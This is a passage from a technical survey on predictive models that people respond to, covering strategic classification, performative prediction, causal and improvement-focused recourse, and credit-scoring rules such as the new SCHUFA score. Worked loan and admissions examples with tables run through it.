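The experiment distinguishes the three explanations that past records could not. When there are many features and rules, Harris and colleagues do the same calculation by two-stage least squares. They estimate how the features and the outcomes each vary with the published rule, then combine the two estimates to find the effect of each feature.

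They tested this with simulated university applicants, modelled on data from 1,000 real students. In the simulation, high-school grades affected college grades but scores on the SAT, an admissions test, did not. Applicants from advantaged backgrounds had higher SAT scores and did better at college. Over 5,000 rounds, the ordinary least squares estimate stayed at about 0.05 points of college grade average per 100 SAT points. The instrumental-variable estimate approached the true value of zero, and its error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of applicants.

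The random variation can be small, but learning is then slower. Harris and colleagues prove a bound on the error that doubles when the variance of the published weights is halved, and compensating for this takes four times as many applicants. They accept that people may consider random rules unfair, and let the decision-maker choose how much variation is acceptable. Past rule changes can also serve as instruments, without a new experiment. But if a lender tightened its rule during a recession, applicants' circumstances would have changed at the same time, and the third condition would fail.

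Harris and colleagues point out that the second condition fails for the car insurer in Shavit and colleagues' setting. A rule that rewards owning a car also makes people drive more defensively, which the insurer can't see. Two-stage least squares would therefore estimate the effect of car ownership as +2, although its own effect is zero. This error would matter to a researcher who wanted the true coefficients, but it matters less to an insurer that only wants better outcomes, because the insurer is interested in the total effect of publishing a rule. In both papers, the outcome-maximizing rule depends only on how outcomes vary with the published rule.

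### Checks a designer can make before publication

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to avoid recommending actions that improve a prediction but not the real outcome, without experimenting on applicants. The method starts from a known causal graph, which shows which features affect one another and the outcome, and how strongly. It uses the graph to calculate how a recommended action would change both a person's features and her real outcome. For example, opening dummy credit card accounts could raise her credit score without improving her ability to repay. The calculation depends on the graph, which the designer has to obtain from elsewhere.

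Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, consider predictors that use only direct causes of the outcome. People cannot game such a predictor by changing the outcome's effects. When the designer doesn't know the causal graph, Kühne and colleagues propose comparing records from several environments, such as different places or periods, to look for a set of features whose relationship with the outcome is the same in all of them.

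This can expose the confounder in the education example. Suppose that in a second region, the part of education unrelated to family background has a variance of 3 instead of 1. If y = U, the fitted slope there is 1/4, compared with 1/2 in the first region. If y = 0.5x + noise, the slope is 1/2 in both. A lender that found different slopes would have good reason to doubt the covariate shift assumption. Equal slopes would be weaker evidence in its favor, because the regions might not differ in a way that reveals the problem. Kühne and colleagues also warn that a relationship stable across the training environments may change after publication.

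Kühne and colleagues tried their methods on a physical device, a tunnel containing a light source and several sensors. The device's makers had published part of its causal graph and warned that there might be other effects or hidden confounders that it did not show. Tests on the data contradicted the graph when it was treated as complete, and Kühne and colleagues suspect that background light was affecting all the sensors. A predictor that relied on the incorrect graph left out two useful sensors and made larger errors. A method that compared three environments found the better set of features without using the graph. If a partial graph can mislead in a small, purpose-built device, a designer should be more cautious about one for human health or finances. The test measured prediction errors and manipulation, but not whether anyone's outcome improved.

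Another common check is a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much a hidden confounder of a given strength would change an estimate. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compared causal estimates from observational data with the results of an experiment. The estimates for one outcome matched the experiment, and those for another were somewhat biased. Yet the sensitivity analysis showed the accurate estimates as fragile and the biased ones as robust. The accurately estimated effect was only about 0.03 standard deviations, so even a weak confounder could have overturned it. The other effect was much larger, so a moderate bias left most of it in place. A sensitivity analysis can therefore help a designer judge whether a large effect might be zero, but it cannot confirm that an estimate is accurate.

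### What each approach demands

| Approach | What the designer needs | When it can guide the model |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming covariate shift, as Rosenfeld and colleagues do | Past records, and good reason to rule out hidden confounders | Before publication |
| Using a known causal graph, as Avasarala and colleagues do | Reliable knowledge of causes and their strengths | Before publication |
| Comparing environments, as Kühne and colleagues do | Records from places or periods that differ in informative ways | Before publication |
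| Publishing several rules, as Shavit and colleagues do | A group of people for each rule, and their later outcomes | After outcomes arrive |
| Using rules as instruments, as Harris and colleagues do | Rules that vary independently of applicants, and hidden factors that their actions do not change | After outcomes arrive, or earlier if suitable past changes exist |

The two experimental approaches require weaker assumptions about hidden causes, but they need outcomes for everyone who responds. A mortgage lender observes repayment only for applicants it approves. Each published rule would also affect who gets approved, so borrowers approved under different rules could differ in repayment even if nobody's ability to repay had changed. The publisher of a heart-risk calculator could easily show visitors different versions at random, but it would have to persuade them to stay in contact for years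 to find out who became ill.

Car insurance and short-term loans are better suited to experiments because claims and missed payments can appear within months. A lender with slower outcomes has to base its first published model on an assumption or on causal evidence from elsewhere. It could still randomly assign applicants to two or three versions of the model that it considers equally reasonable, and use early payment records to begin testing the assumption while most of the loans are outstanding.

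## Improving outcomes and staying accurate are different aims

Lookahead regularization is one of several approaches to predictive models that people respond to. Most researchers in this area try to keep the model accurate, which is a different aim from improving people's outcomes. The approaches differ in which quantities they compare. If x′ and y′ are a person's features and outcome after she responds to the model, the comparisons are:

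| Aim | What the designer compares |
|---|---|
| Accuracy-only training | f(x) with y |
| Strategic classification | f(x′) with y |
| Performative prediction | f(x′) with y′ |
| Improvement | y′ with y |

Lookahead training compares f(x) with y and adds a penalty based on how y′ is likely to compare with y. It doesn't compare f(x′) with any outcome, so the model's predictions may be inaccurate for people who have already acted on them.

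### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children whose parents own more books do better at school. If a school selected students by the number of books at home, parents could buy books and leave them unread. The paper models this as a game in which a designer first publishes a classifier f, which labels each person 1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). Each person then makes her best response, weighing the decision against the cost of changing her features. Moving from −1 to 1 is a gain of 2, so a person who would be rejected changes her features if she can get accepted at a cost of less than 2.

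The designer's payoff is

the probability that f(x′) = h(x)

where h(x) is the correct class for the person's original features. This payoff leaves out what people spend on changing their features. It also leaves out any effect on their real outcomes, because h depends on x and not on x′.

Suppose a lender judges applicants by one financial score, x, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant with score x repays with probability x, and the lender accepts everyone at or above a threshold. Raising a score takes effort proportional to the increase, and acceptance is worth the effort to applicants if they need to raise their score by no more than 0.2. For now, assume that raising a score does not change the applicant's chance of repaying.

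If nobody responded, the best threshold would be 0.5 and the lender would make the wrong decision for 25% of applicants. Once people respond to that threshold, the lender accepts everyone who started at 0.3 or above, and the error rises to 29%. The lender can undo this by raising the threshold to 0.7, which only applicants who started at 0.5 or above can reach. It then accepts the same people as if nobody had responded, and the error returns to 25%. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that a shift of this kind works for linear classifiers with several features, if the effort needed to raise each feature is proportional to the increase.

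This is a complete success by the designer's measure. But the 20% of applicants who started between 0.5 and 0.7 now have to give up, on average, half of what acceptance is worth to get a decision they would otherwise have got for nothing, even though nobody is any more likely to repay.

### When the changes are real

Now suppose that raising the score also raises the chance of repaying, so that someone who moves from 0.6 to 0.7 becomes as reliable as anyone else at 0.7. For a threshold t between 0.2 and 1, the lender's error after people respond is

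0.2 × (1 − t) + (1 − t)²/2 + (t − 0.2)²/2

The first term covers the fifth of applicants who move up to t, each of whom fails to repay with probability 1 − t. The second covers people already above t who fail to repay, and the third covers rejected people who would have repaid. At t = 0.5, the terms are 0.1, 0.125 and 0.045, for a total error of 0.27. At t = 0.7, they are 0.06, 0.045 and 0.125, for a total of 0.23, the lowest possible.

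The people who move gain 0.1 on average and make up a fifth of the population, so the average chance of repaying rises by 0.02. The rise is the same at every threshold from 0.2 to 1, although the error varies between 0.23 and 0.48. The threshold does affect who improves. At 0.5, it is people who started between 0.3 and 0.5, and at 0.7, it is people who started between 0.5 and 0.7.

The average gain stays constant because the chance of repaying rises at a steady rate. With other curves, a more accurate threshold can bring more improvement or less. In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for the threshold that would be best if nobody responded, and the second is for the threshold with the lowest error after people respond:

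| Chance of repaying | Threshold | Error after the response | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0.270 → 0.230 | 0.020 → 0.020 |
| x² | 0.707 → 0.921 | 0.221 → 0.161 | 0.026 → 0.034 |
| 1 − (1 − x)² | 0.293 → 0.479 | 0.226 → 0.172 | 0.031 → 0.024 |

In the last row, extra points matter most to people with low scores. Raising the threshold makes the lender more accurate, but it moves the incentive to people who benefit less from extra points, so average improvement falls by about a quarter.

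Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, also allow outcomes to change, but train their classifiers for accuracy. They point out that accuracy and improvement often go together, because if an applicant becomes qualified while trying to get accepted, accepting them is correct. Still, the two "remain distinct", and any change in outcomes, even an improvement, can make predictions less accurate.

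A designer who wants accuracy in the long run can gain from risky actions that lookahead training is meant to prevent. Horowitz and Rosenfeld consider a designer who retrains the classifier several times. They add a regularization term that encourages people to move to places where data are scarce, because the outcomes there will help to train later versions. Lookahead regularization tends to steer people away from such places because the uncertainty intervals there are wide.

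### Learning when people can improve

Theorists have recently studied how much data a designer needs to classify people accurately when they can really improve. Their work builds on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a standard way to define successful learning. A learner sees randomly drawn examples with their correct labels and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a classifier whose error is at most ε. Here ε is the error the designer will tolerate, and δ allows for an unlucky sample. Almost any interesting problem requires at least about 1/ε examples, so no finite sample guarantees zero error.

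*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) shows that zero error becomes possible when people can improve. It assumes that a sharp rule, rather than a probability, determines who is qualified. Suppose that everyone with a score of 0.5 or more is qualified, nobody else is, and the designer doesn't know the cutoff. People can again raise their scores by up to 0.2.

The designer sets the threshold at the lowest score of any qualified person in the sample. It can't be below 0.5, so anyone who reaches it is qualified. If it is at most 0.7, every qualified person can reach it, and the classifier makes no errors. The threshold is above 0.7 only if no example falls between 0.5 and 0.7. With 14 examples and evenly spread scores, the chance of that is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%.

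Thresholds that make no errors can produce very different amounts of improvement. A threshold of 0.5 would lead everyone who started between 0.3 and 0.5, 20% of the population, to become qualified. A threshold of 0.7 also makes no errors, but everyone who moves up to it was already qualified. Attias and colleagues do not count this needless effort as a mistake.

The two aims can be compatible. Attias and colleagues show that, in a model where people can move between neighbouring points in a network, a learner can reach zero error and also let people improve whenever improving would get them accepted. But the designer has to aim for both. A doctoral thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026), therefore treats setting targets that maximize improvement as a separate problem from classifying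 improving people accurately.

#### Why cautious classifiers do well

The designer in this example chose the highest threshold that fitted the data. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) examines why such caution works. If a classifier wrongly rejects someone, she may be able to move to a point where it accepts her. But if it wrongly accepts people at some point, others may move there to be accepted, so a rare mistake can become common.

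Attias and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose people are qualified if their scores are between 0.25 and 0.75, except at one score that the designer doesn't know. People inside this range can't change their scores, and people outside it can move anywhere. An ordinary learner could ignore the exception, because practically nobody starts there. But if the classifier accepts that score, everyone outside the range might move to it. The designer can avoid this risk by rejecting most of the range, but would then reject qualified people who can't move. The expected error is at least 25%, however many examples the designer collects.

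This result assumes that when people can choose between several points that the model accepts, they pick one where they would be unqualified. Real applicants may not do this, though Attias and colleagues note that the assumption makes sense if becoming qualified takes more effort.

The example also breaks the usual link between a classifier's flexibility and the data needed to train it. The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a family of classifiers as the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. In ordinary PAC learning, a family is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The family in the example has a finite VC dimension, but it cannot be learned once people respond. If everyone can change to any profile, however, a designer can handle even a family with infinite VC dimension by accepting a single profile known to be qualified, because everyone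 will adopt it.

Sharma and Sun work out which families of classifiers a designer can learn no matter what changes people can make, when the designer must choose a classifier from the family. The family must have a finite VC dimension. It must also contain a most cautious classifier for any sample that includes an unqualified person, meaning one that fits the sample and accepts only people whom every other classifier in the family that fits the sample would accept.

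Caution is harder when the labels contain mistakes, because the lowest-scoring person labeled "qualified" in the sample may just have been lucky. Sharma and Sun give the example of a weak student whose exam happened to cover the few topics she had revised. They develop methods for linear classifiers that still reach the lowest achievable error, under assumptions about the label mistakes and the distribution of features.

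Attias and colleagues also trained classifiers to be cautious by penalizing wrongful acceptances more heavily, and tested them on three real datasets and one synthetic one. These classifiers often started with higher error rates, but the rates fell quickly, sometimes to zero, as the people they had rejected improved.

This kind of caution protects the designer from accepting unqualified people, whereas lookahead regularization is meant to protect the people who act. Attias and colleagues mention an athlete who builds strength at the expense of endurance, when endurance is what matters. Their measure counts an error if the classifier selects her as a result, but not if she ends up worse off and the classifier correctly rejects her.

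#### Linear classifiers and the order of thresholds

Shrivastava and colleagues study outcomes that are a matter of chance. They assume that the chance of a good outcome depends on a weighted sum of features, that no weight is negative, and that the chance never falls as the sum rises. They also assume that people respond only by raising features, so nobody's chance can fall. The absence of harm follows from these assumptions rather than from the training, which optimizes only accuracy.

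For a single feature, the paper compares the best thresholds if nobody responds, if all responses are gaming, and if responses bring real improvement. It states that the threshold for real improvement always lies between the other two, but the x² row in the earlier table is a counterexample. The best threshold is 0.707 if nobody responds and 0.907 if all responses are gaming, but error under real improvement is lowest at 0.921. The example meets the paper's stated conditions, a strictly increasing chance and a cost proportional to the increase in the feature. The proof fails because it multiplies an inequality by a negative quantity without reversing the inequality.

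To see why the order fails, suppose the lender raises the threshold from 0.907 to 0.917. The 20% of applicants who move up to the new threshold each become about 0.018 more likely to repay, which lowers the total error by about 0.0036. For the 1% of applicants who can no longer reach the threshold, the chance of a wrong decision rises from about 0.18 to 0.5, which adds about 0.0032. The higher threshold is therefore slightly more accurate.

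The difference matters little in practice here, since the error is 0.1616 at the gaming threshold and 0.1614 at the best one. The paper's main practical recommendation also holds. A designer who can't estimate how outcomes respond will be at least as accurate with the gaming threshold as with the one that ignores responses. People who can no longer reach the threshold had at best an even chance of a good outcome after moving, so rejecting them where they started is no less accurate. People who now have to move up to the threshold become more likely to have a good outcome, so accepting them is correct more often.

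Shrivastava and colleagues compared their method with standard training, training against gaming, and the cautious approach of Attias and colleagues on five datasets. On three of the datasets, the most accurate classifier also led the most people to improve. On ACS Income, a census dataset, their method had an error of 6.4% and 2,310 people improved, compared with 40.6% and 1,330 for standard training.

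On the other two datasets, a more accurate method led fewer people to improve. On Adult, another census dataset, the new method had an error of 15.8% and led 104 people to improve, while standard training had an error of 62.4% and led 153 to improve. On synthetic data, the new method had an error of 6.3% and led 192 people to improve, compared with 8.1% and 238 for the cautious method. All these improvements are simulated. The researchers chose features associated with better outcomes and used a model fitted to past records to estimate how people fared after changing them.

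### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a broader problem, in which publishing or using a model changes the data it is later applied to. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of θ is the model's average loss on D(θ). Strategic classification is a special case in which the data change because people alter their features.

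A designer can aim for either of two kinds of model:

- A **stable** model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it brings about. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- An **optimal** model has the lowest performative risk. No other model would do better on the data that the other model would bring about.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Their numbers can also describe a loan. Suppose applicants come from two groups of equal size, and a low predicted chance of repaying leads the lender to charge more interest, which makes repayment harder. The predicted chance is 0.5 + θ for the stronger group and 0.5 − θ for the weaker one. The true chances are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. For the weaker group, four models give these results:

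| Model | θ | Predicted chance | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.250 |
| Accuracy-only | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.183 |

The weaker group's chance of repaying falls as the error falls. The stronger group gains as much as the weaker one loses, so the average outcome stays the same. If all applicants belonged to the weaker group, the same four models would have the same errors, and every gain in accuracy would lower every applicant's chance of repaying.

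The optimal model's predictions are further from the true probabilities than the stable model's. It gives the weaker group a 17% chance of repaying when the true figure is 23%. Predicting this low reduces the average error because it pushes the true chance further from 50%, which makes each applicant's outcome easier to predict. When predictions affect outcomes, a designer can therefore reduce the error by making people's outcomes more predictable, even if this harms them.

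In this example, repeatedly retraining on the data that each model produces leads to the stable model. Starting from the accuracy-only model, which has θ = 0.2, successive rounds give 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges in this way if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount). Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge.

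Later work weakens the requirements for reaching stability. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a learning algorithm converges to stability, however the data respond to its models, if its average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to reach stability while publishing few models, since publishing a new one often takes far more resources than collecting data. Its solution can be a mixture of models, from which the designer draws one at random. Both papers still define stability by the loss on the resulting data, so a stable model may lead people to good or bad outcomes.

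A designer can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data produced by its use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because it requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own use would produce.

### Predictions that change outcomes directly

In lookahead training, a prediction affects a person's outcome only if she changes her features. The interest rate in the loan example works differently, because it changes the applicant's chance of repaying while her recorded features stay the same. This is called outcome performativity. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, define it for yes-or-no outcomes by writing the chance of an outcome as

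p*(x, ŷ)

where ŷ is the prediction the person received. The chance depends on both x and ŷ, so two people with identical features can have different prospects because they received different predictions. In that case, a model of outcomes that uses only x, like the one lookahead training relies on, will miss part of the effect.

Sometimes the only reason to make a prediction is to change the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. Suppose a student has a 30% chance of graduating without help, and the model predicts 30%. The expected squared error is 0.21. If the school's help raises her chance to 80%, the error rises to 0.41. If the school instead gives up on her and her chance falls to 10%, the error falls to 0.13, so someone judging the system by its accuracy would prefer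 this outcome to the one in which the school helps her.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a related conflict between changing a population and learning about it. The paper uses German employment records from 1975 to 2017 to study job centres that give training places to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. If the training works, these people find jobs sooner and the predictions turn out wrong. The paper derives a limit on the gap between a model's error in the sample and its error in the wider population. This limit becomes looser as job centres assign more people to training, so the error in the sample gives a weaker guarantee about the error in the population.

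Designers may not know whether their predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning predictions at random before training a model, then comparing outcomes between the groups. If the chances of a good outcome are α₀ and α₁ and s is their sum, they estimate that each group needs at least

3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2(α₀ − α₁)²)

people for a test at the usual 5% significance level. To distinguish chances of 50% and 60%, this gives about 190 people per group. For 50% and 51%, it gives about 19,200. Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula finds the point where an average result would just reach significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time.

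The test also assumes that a prediction affects everyone in the same way. If it helped some people as much as it harmed others, the two groups could have the same average outcome and the test would detect no effect. And random predictions are easier to justify for film recommendations than for loans or palliative care, where a wrong prediction can do serious harm.

### When a predicted outcome helps to choose an action

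Even a perfect prediction that doesn't itself change anything may be of little use to someone deciding what to do. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) considers a planner who can measure one thing about each person before deciding whether and how to help. It compares each measurement's accuracy in predicting the outcome with its action value, the average benefit of the best actions it allows, minus their cost.

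One of their examples is a college that wants students to return for a second year. In a simple version, a student returns only if she has enough time to study and has mastered the necessary mathematics. A quarter of students lack time and, independently, a quarter lack the mathematics. Financial aid fixes the first problem and tutoring fixes the second. The college can offer each student only one of them, at a cost equal to half the value of her returning. The formulas that Liu and colleagues give for two such conditions produce these results:

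| What the college learns about each student | Accuracy in predicting return | Action value |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she will return without help | 100% | 0 |
| Whether she has enough time | 81% | 0.063 |
| Whether mathematics is her only problem | 75% | 0.094 |

The ranking by action value is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. Of the students who won't return, 43% lack only time, 43% lack only mathematics and 14% lack both. Aid or tutoring therefore has a 43% chance of working, which is too low to justify a cost of half the benefit. A college that knew only which students would leave would do no better than one that knew nothing. If it learned that a student lacked time, aid would work in 75% of cases, and if it learned that she lacked only mathematics, tutoring would always work.

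If the cost of help fell to 0.3, the action value of the outcome prediction would rise to 0.056, but the other two measurements would still be worth more, at 0.113 and 0.131. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a general class of yes-or-no problems, predicting the outcome is the best guide only when a single action is decisive. For example, if only tutoring could make a difference, the college would just need to know who was going to leave.

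These results apply to a planner who sees one prediction per person and already knows how each condition affects the outcome. A visitor to an online risk calculator can also change her answers and see how the prediction changes. This could tell her which action to take, as measuring study time does for the college, but only if the model reflects cause and effect accurately.

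## Credit scoring and advice to rejected applicants

A rejected borrower usually gets less information than a visitor to an online risk calculator. She may get a score, a short list of reasons or, occasionally, a simulator that estimates how a change would affect her score. She can learn something about the model from each of these, but not how an action would change her actual chance of repaying.

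### What lenders must disclose

In the United States, Regulation B of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires lenders to notify applicants they reject and to give specific, principal reasons. Saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender can include the reasons in the notice or, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains, tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the regulation still requires reasons.

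In the European Union, the rules in *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) on consumer credit apply from 20 November 2026. Lenders must tell applicants about a rejection without delay. When an assessment involves automated processing, applicants can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, give their own view, and request a review of the decision. The European Parliament summarizes these rights as a right to human intervention.

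These rules entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation, but not to advice that would help her. If she was rejected because of a short credit history, she may be able to do little except wait.

### A score that people can calculate themselves

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people. In March 2026 it introduced a score that, as Fiedler (2026) reported in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, consumers can work out for themselves. SCHUFA adds up points for twelve criteria to get a total between 100 and 999, and shows consumers the same score as companies. Four of the criteria are:

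| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100, for a default the person has just settled | 264, for no default |
| Inquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0, for three or more | 117, for none |
| Age of current address | 0, for the first seven months | 94, from 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0, for the first six months | 81, from 15 years |

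Someone who sets up automatic payments to avoid missing bills protects her points for payment defaults. She also becomes more reliable at repaying, which is what a lender wants to predict. Settling an unpaid default helps too, because SCHUFA gives no score to people who have one.

The address criterion can reward a choice that leaves an applicant less able to repay. A tenant who has lived in the same place for ten years gets 63 points for it. If she moves to another city for a better-paid job, she loses all 63, although the higher salary would probably make it easier for her to repay a loan. She could keep the points by turning the job down. SCHUFA justifies the criterion by saying that people who have moved recently are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. That may be true, but it compares different people, and staying at the same address need not make any one of them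 more reliable.

A first credit card lowers a person's SCHUFA score before raising it. Someone with no card gets 24 points, and a new cardholder gets none. The application also reduces her points for inquiries from 117 to 82, so she loses 59 points in total. After a year with no other applications, she is one point below her starting score, and after five years she is 35 points above it. A simulator could show her these changes, and Logan's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026* describes plans for one that would cover new loans and cancelled cards. It would not show her whether the card would make her better or worse at paying her debts.

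*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), describes people who felt they had to consider their credit scores before changing providers or signing contracts. One complained of losing points for regularly switching to better deals. Another had more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts, but scored only 695. The federation selected especially striking complaints from its advice centres, so the report does not show how common these experiences are.

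Lookahead training would not necessarily correct the address criterion. Under the covariate shift assumption, a model trained this way only on SCHUFA's records would predict that a person who stayed at the same address would become as reliable as other long-term residents. No lender appears to have said publicly that it trains with a penalty for actions unlikely to improve outcomes, but lenders seldom publish their training objectives, so one could be doing this privately.

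### Changing the advice instead of the model

A lender can also keep its model and change what it recommends to rejected applicants. Researchers use the term recourse for a change that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. The main methods all look for the change that takes the least effort, but they impose different conditions:

- A **counterfactual explanation** finds the nearest set of features x′ that the model would accept.
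- **Causal recourse** finds an action after which the model would accept the person with at least a chosen probability. It takes into account that changing one feature can change others.
- **Improvement-focused causal recourse** finds an action after which the person's real outcome would be good with at least a chosen probability.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) introduced the last of these in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*. They argue that a lender shouldn't recommend an action that changes its prediction without making the applicant more likely to repay. If the lender promises to accept people who follow such advice, it commits to approving loans that it should expect to default. If it makes no promise, applicants may follow the advice and still be rejected.

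#### Three recommendations for one applicant

Suppose a lender accepts people with a predicted repayment chance of at least 90%. An applicant's chance is 80%, which leaves her six points short on the lender's scale. She has three options, each of which she can repeat:

| Action | Effort | Direct points | Points including knock-on effects | Change in her real chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
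| Add a bill she already pays to her credit file | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Open a store card | 3 | 2 | 6 | None |
| Pay off a debt that costs her €100 a month | 4 | 3 | 3 | +5 percentage points |

The store card earns two points directly. It also adds four payment records to her file, worth one point each. In the past, reliable people tended to have more cards and more payment records, so both features predict repayment without causing it.

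1. A counterfactual explanation treats each feature as separate. The easiest way to gain six points is then to add six bills, for an effort of 6. Three store cards would take 9 and paying off two debts would take 8.
2. Causal recourse includes the payment records that a card would generate. It recommends one store card, for an effort of 3.
3. Improvement-focused recourse, with a target of 90%, ignores the bills and the card because they would leave her real chance at 80%. It recommends paying off two debts, for an effort of 8.

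All three recommendations would get her accepted by the current model, but only paying off the debts would raise her chance of repaying the loan to 90%. With the other two, it would stay at 80%.

#### When improvement leads to acceptance

In this example, paying off two debts is certain to earn her the six points. Usually, an action's effect on her features is uncertain, so she could improve and still be below the threshold. König and colleagues derive a minimum chance of acceptance. Let γ be her chance of a good outcome after the action, t the lender's threshold and η her chance of acceptance. If the model remains accurate on average for people like her, its average prediction for them is γ. Predictions can be at most 1 for people it accepts and at most t for people it rejects, so

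γ ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t

which rearranges to

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and a lender's threshold of t = 0.5, the applicant has at least a 90% chance of acceptance. With t = 0.9, the same γ guarantees only a 50% chance. The guarantee is therefore weaker when a lender accepts only very safe borrowers, although the actual chance of acceptance may be much higher.

König and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated datasets, some of them based on real settings. Where people could change the prediction without changing the outcome, counterfactual explanations and causal recourse almost never improved the outcome. In a test about hiring programmers, both methods recommended only polishing a profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience. Its recommendations took more effort but were also more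 likely to work for other models that fitted the same data about equally well.

The method requires knowledge of what causes what. One version requires a full causal model, including the strength of each effect. Another requires only a graph showing which variables affect which, but it assumes there are no hidden confounders and bases its advice on averages over similar people. The researchers gave their methods correct causal knowledge, which a lender would rarely have.

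Applicants may also ignore good advice if they learn enough about the model to find an easier way to raise their scores. If the lender in the example published its points, the applicant would see that getting a store card takes less than half the effort of paying off two debts. Lookahead training would try to make the card less tempting by changing the points, which might make the model less accurate. Changing only the advice preserves the model's accuracy at first, but applicants can still choose the card.

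Some applicants want to challenge a decision rather than improve their creditworthiness. König and colleagues accept that these people need an explanation of what the model did, even if it points to something they cannot or should not change. For example, an applicant needs to know if the model penalized her for her country of origin.

### When many people follow the same advice

Advice that changes applicants' features also changes the data lenders use to retrain their models. Suppose that everyone who opens the recommended store card ends up with the same profile as an existing group, 90% of whom repay, but the newcomers' chance of repaying is still 80%. If they make up a tenth of the people with that profile, the overall rate falls to 89%. If that is below the lender's threshold, the retrained model rejects everyone with the profile, including people who had the card all along. Because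 each method recommends the change that takes the least effort, it tends to move people only just past the threshold, where a small drop in the repayment rate is enough to reverse the decision.

*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies when this happens. It defines recourse as performatively valid if the best retrained model would still accept the people who qualified under the original model, no matter how much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice.

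Their theory separates causes of the outcome, such as existing debt, from its effects, such as the payment records that reliable people accumulate. If there are no hidden confounders, advice can become invalid only if it tells people to change an effect, or if the model or the advice relies on effects to decide who should do what. A lender could therefore keep its advice valid by avoiding effects altogether, but its predictions might become much less accurate.

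#### How good advice can fail

Advice to change a real cause of an outcome can still fail if the model uses effects of that outcome to predict it. In one of the paper's examples, an employer accepts people who have at least a 50% chance of being qualified. Half the applicants have degrees. All of these applicants have active GitHub profiles, and 55% of them are qualified. Among applicants without degrees, 45% are qualified, and only the qualified ones have active profiles. The employer therefore rejects people who have neither a degree nor an active profile.

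If those people all get degrees, they look exactly like the existing graduates. But the employer had rejected them because their missing profiles were a sign that they were less able to begin with, and a degree makes only 18% of them qualified. Once they provide a fifth of the retraining data, the share of people with both a degree and a profile who are qualified falls from 55% to 43%, and the retrained model rejects everyone with both.

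Improvement-focused recourse avoids this problem under either of two conditions, again assuming no hidden confounders:

- The unrecorded influences on the outcome and its effects change at random between the first decision and the next. A patient's mood on the day of an examination might do so.
- The unrecorded influences stay the same, and people's features reveal the same information about them before and after the action. This holds, for instance, when features have linear effects and the unrecorded influences are simply added to them.

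A borrower's self-discipline and family support probably persist from one application to the next, so a lender would usually have to rely on the condition about unchanged influences. The lender would need evidence that its data had a suitable form.

#### Results after retraining

König and colleagues tested the methods on five invented datasets and on college admissions data. They retrained each model on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had followed its advice. The table gives the change in the acceptance rate for those people, in percentage points, when the new model replaced the old one. For the two causal methods, it uses the versions with a full causal model:

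| Dataset | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added noise | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Non-linear, added noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Non-linear, multiplied noise | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College admissions | −81 | −81 | 0 |

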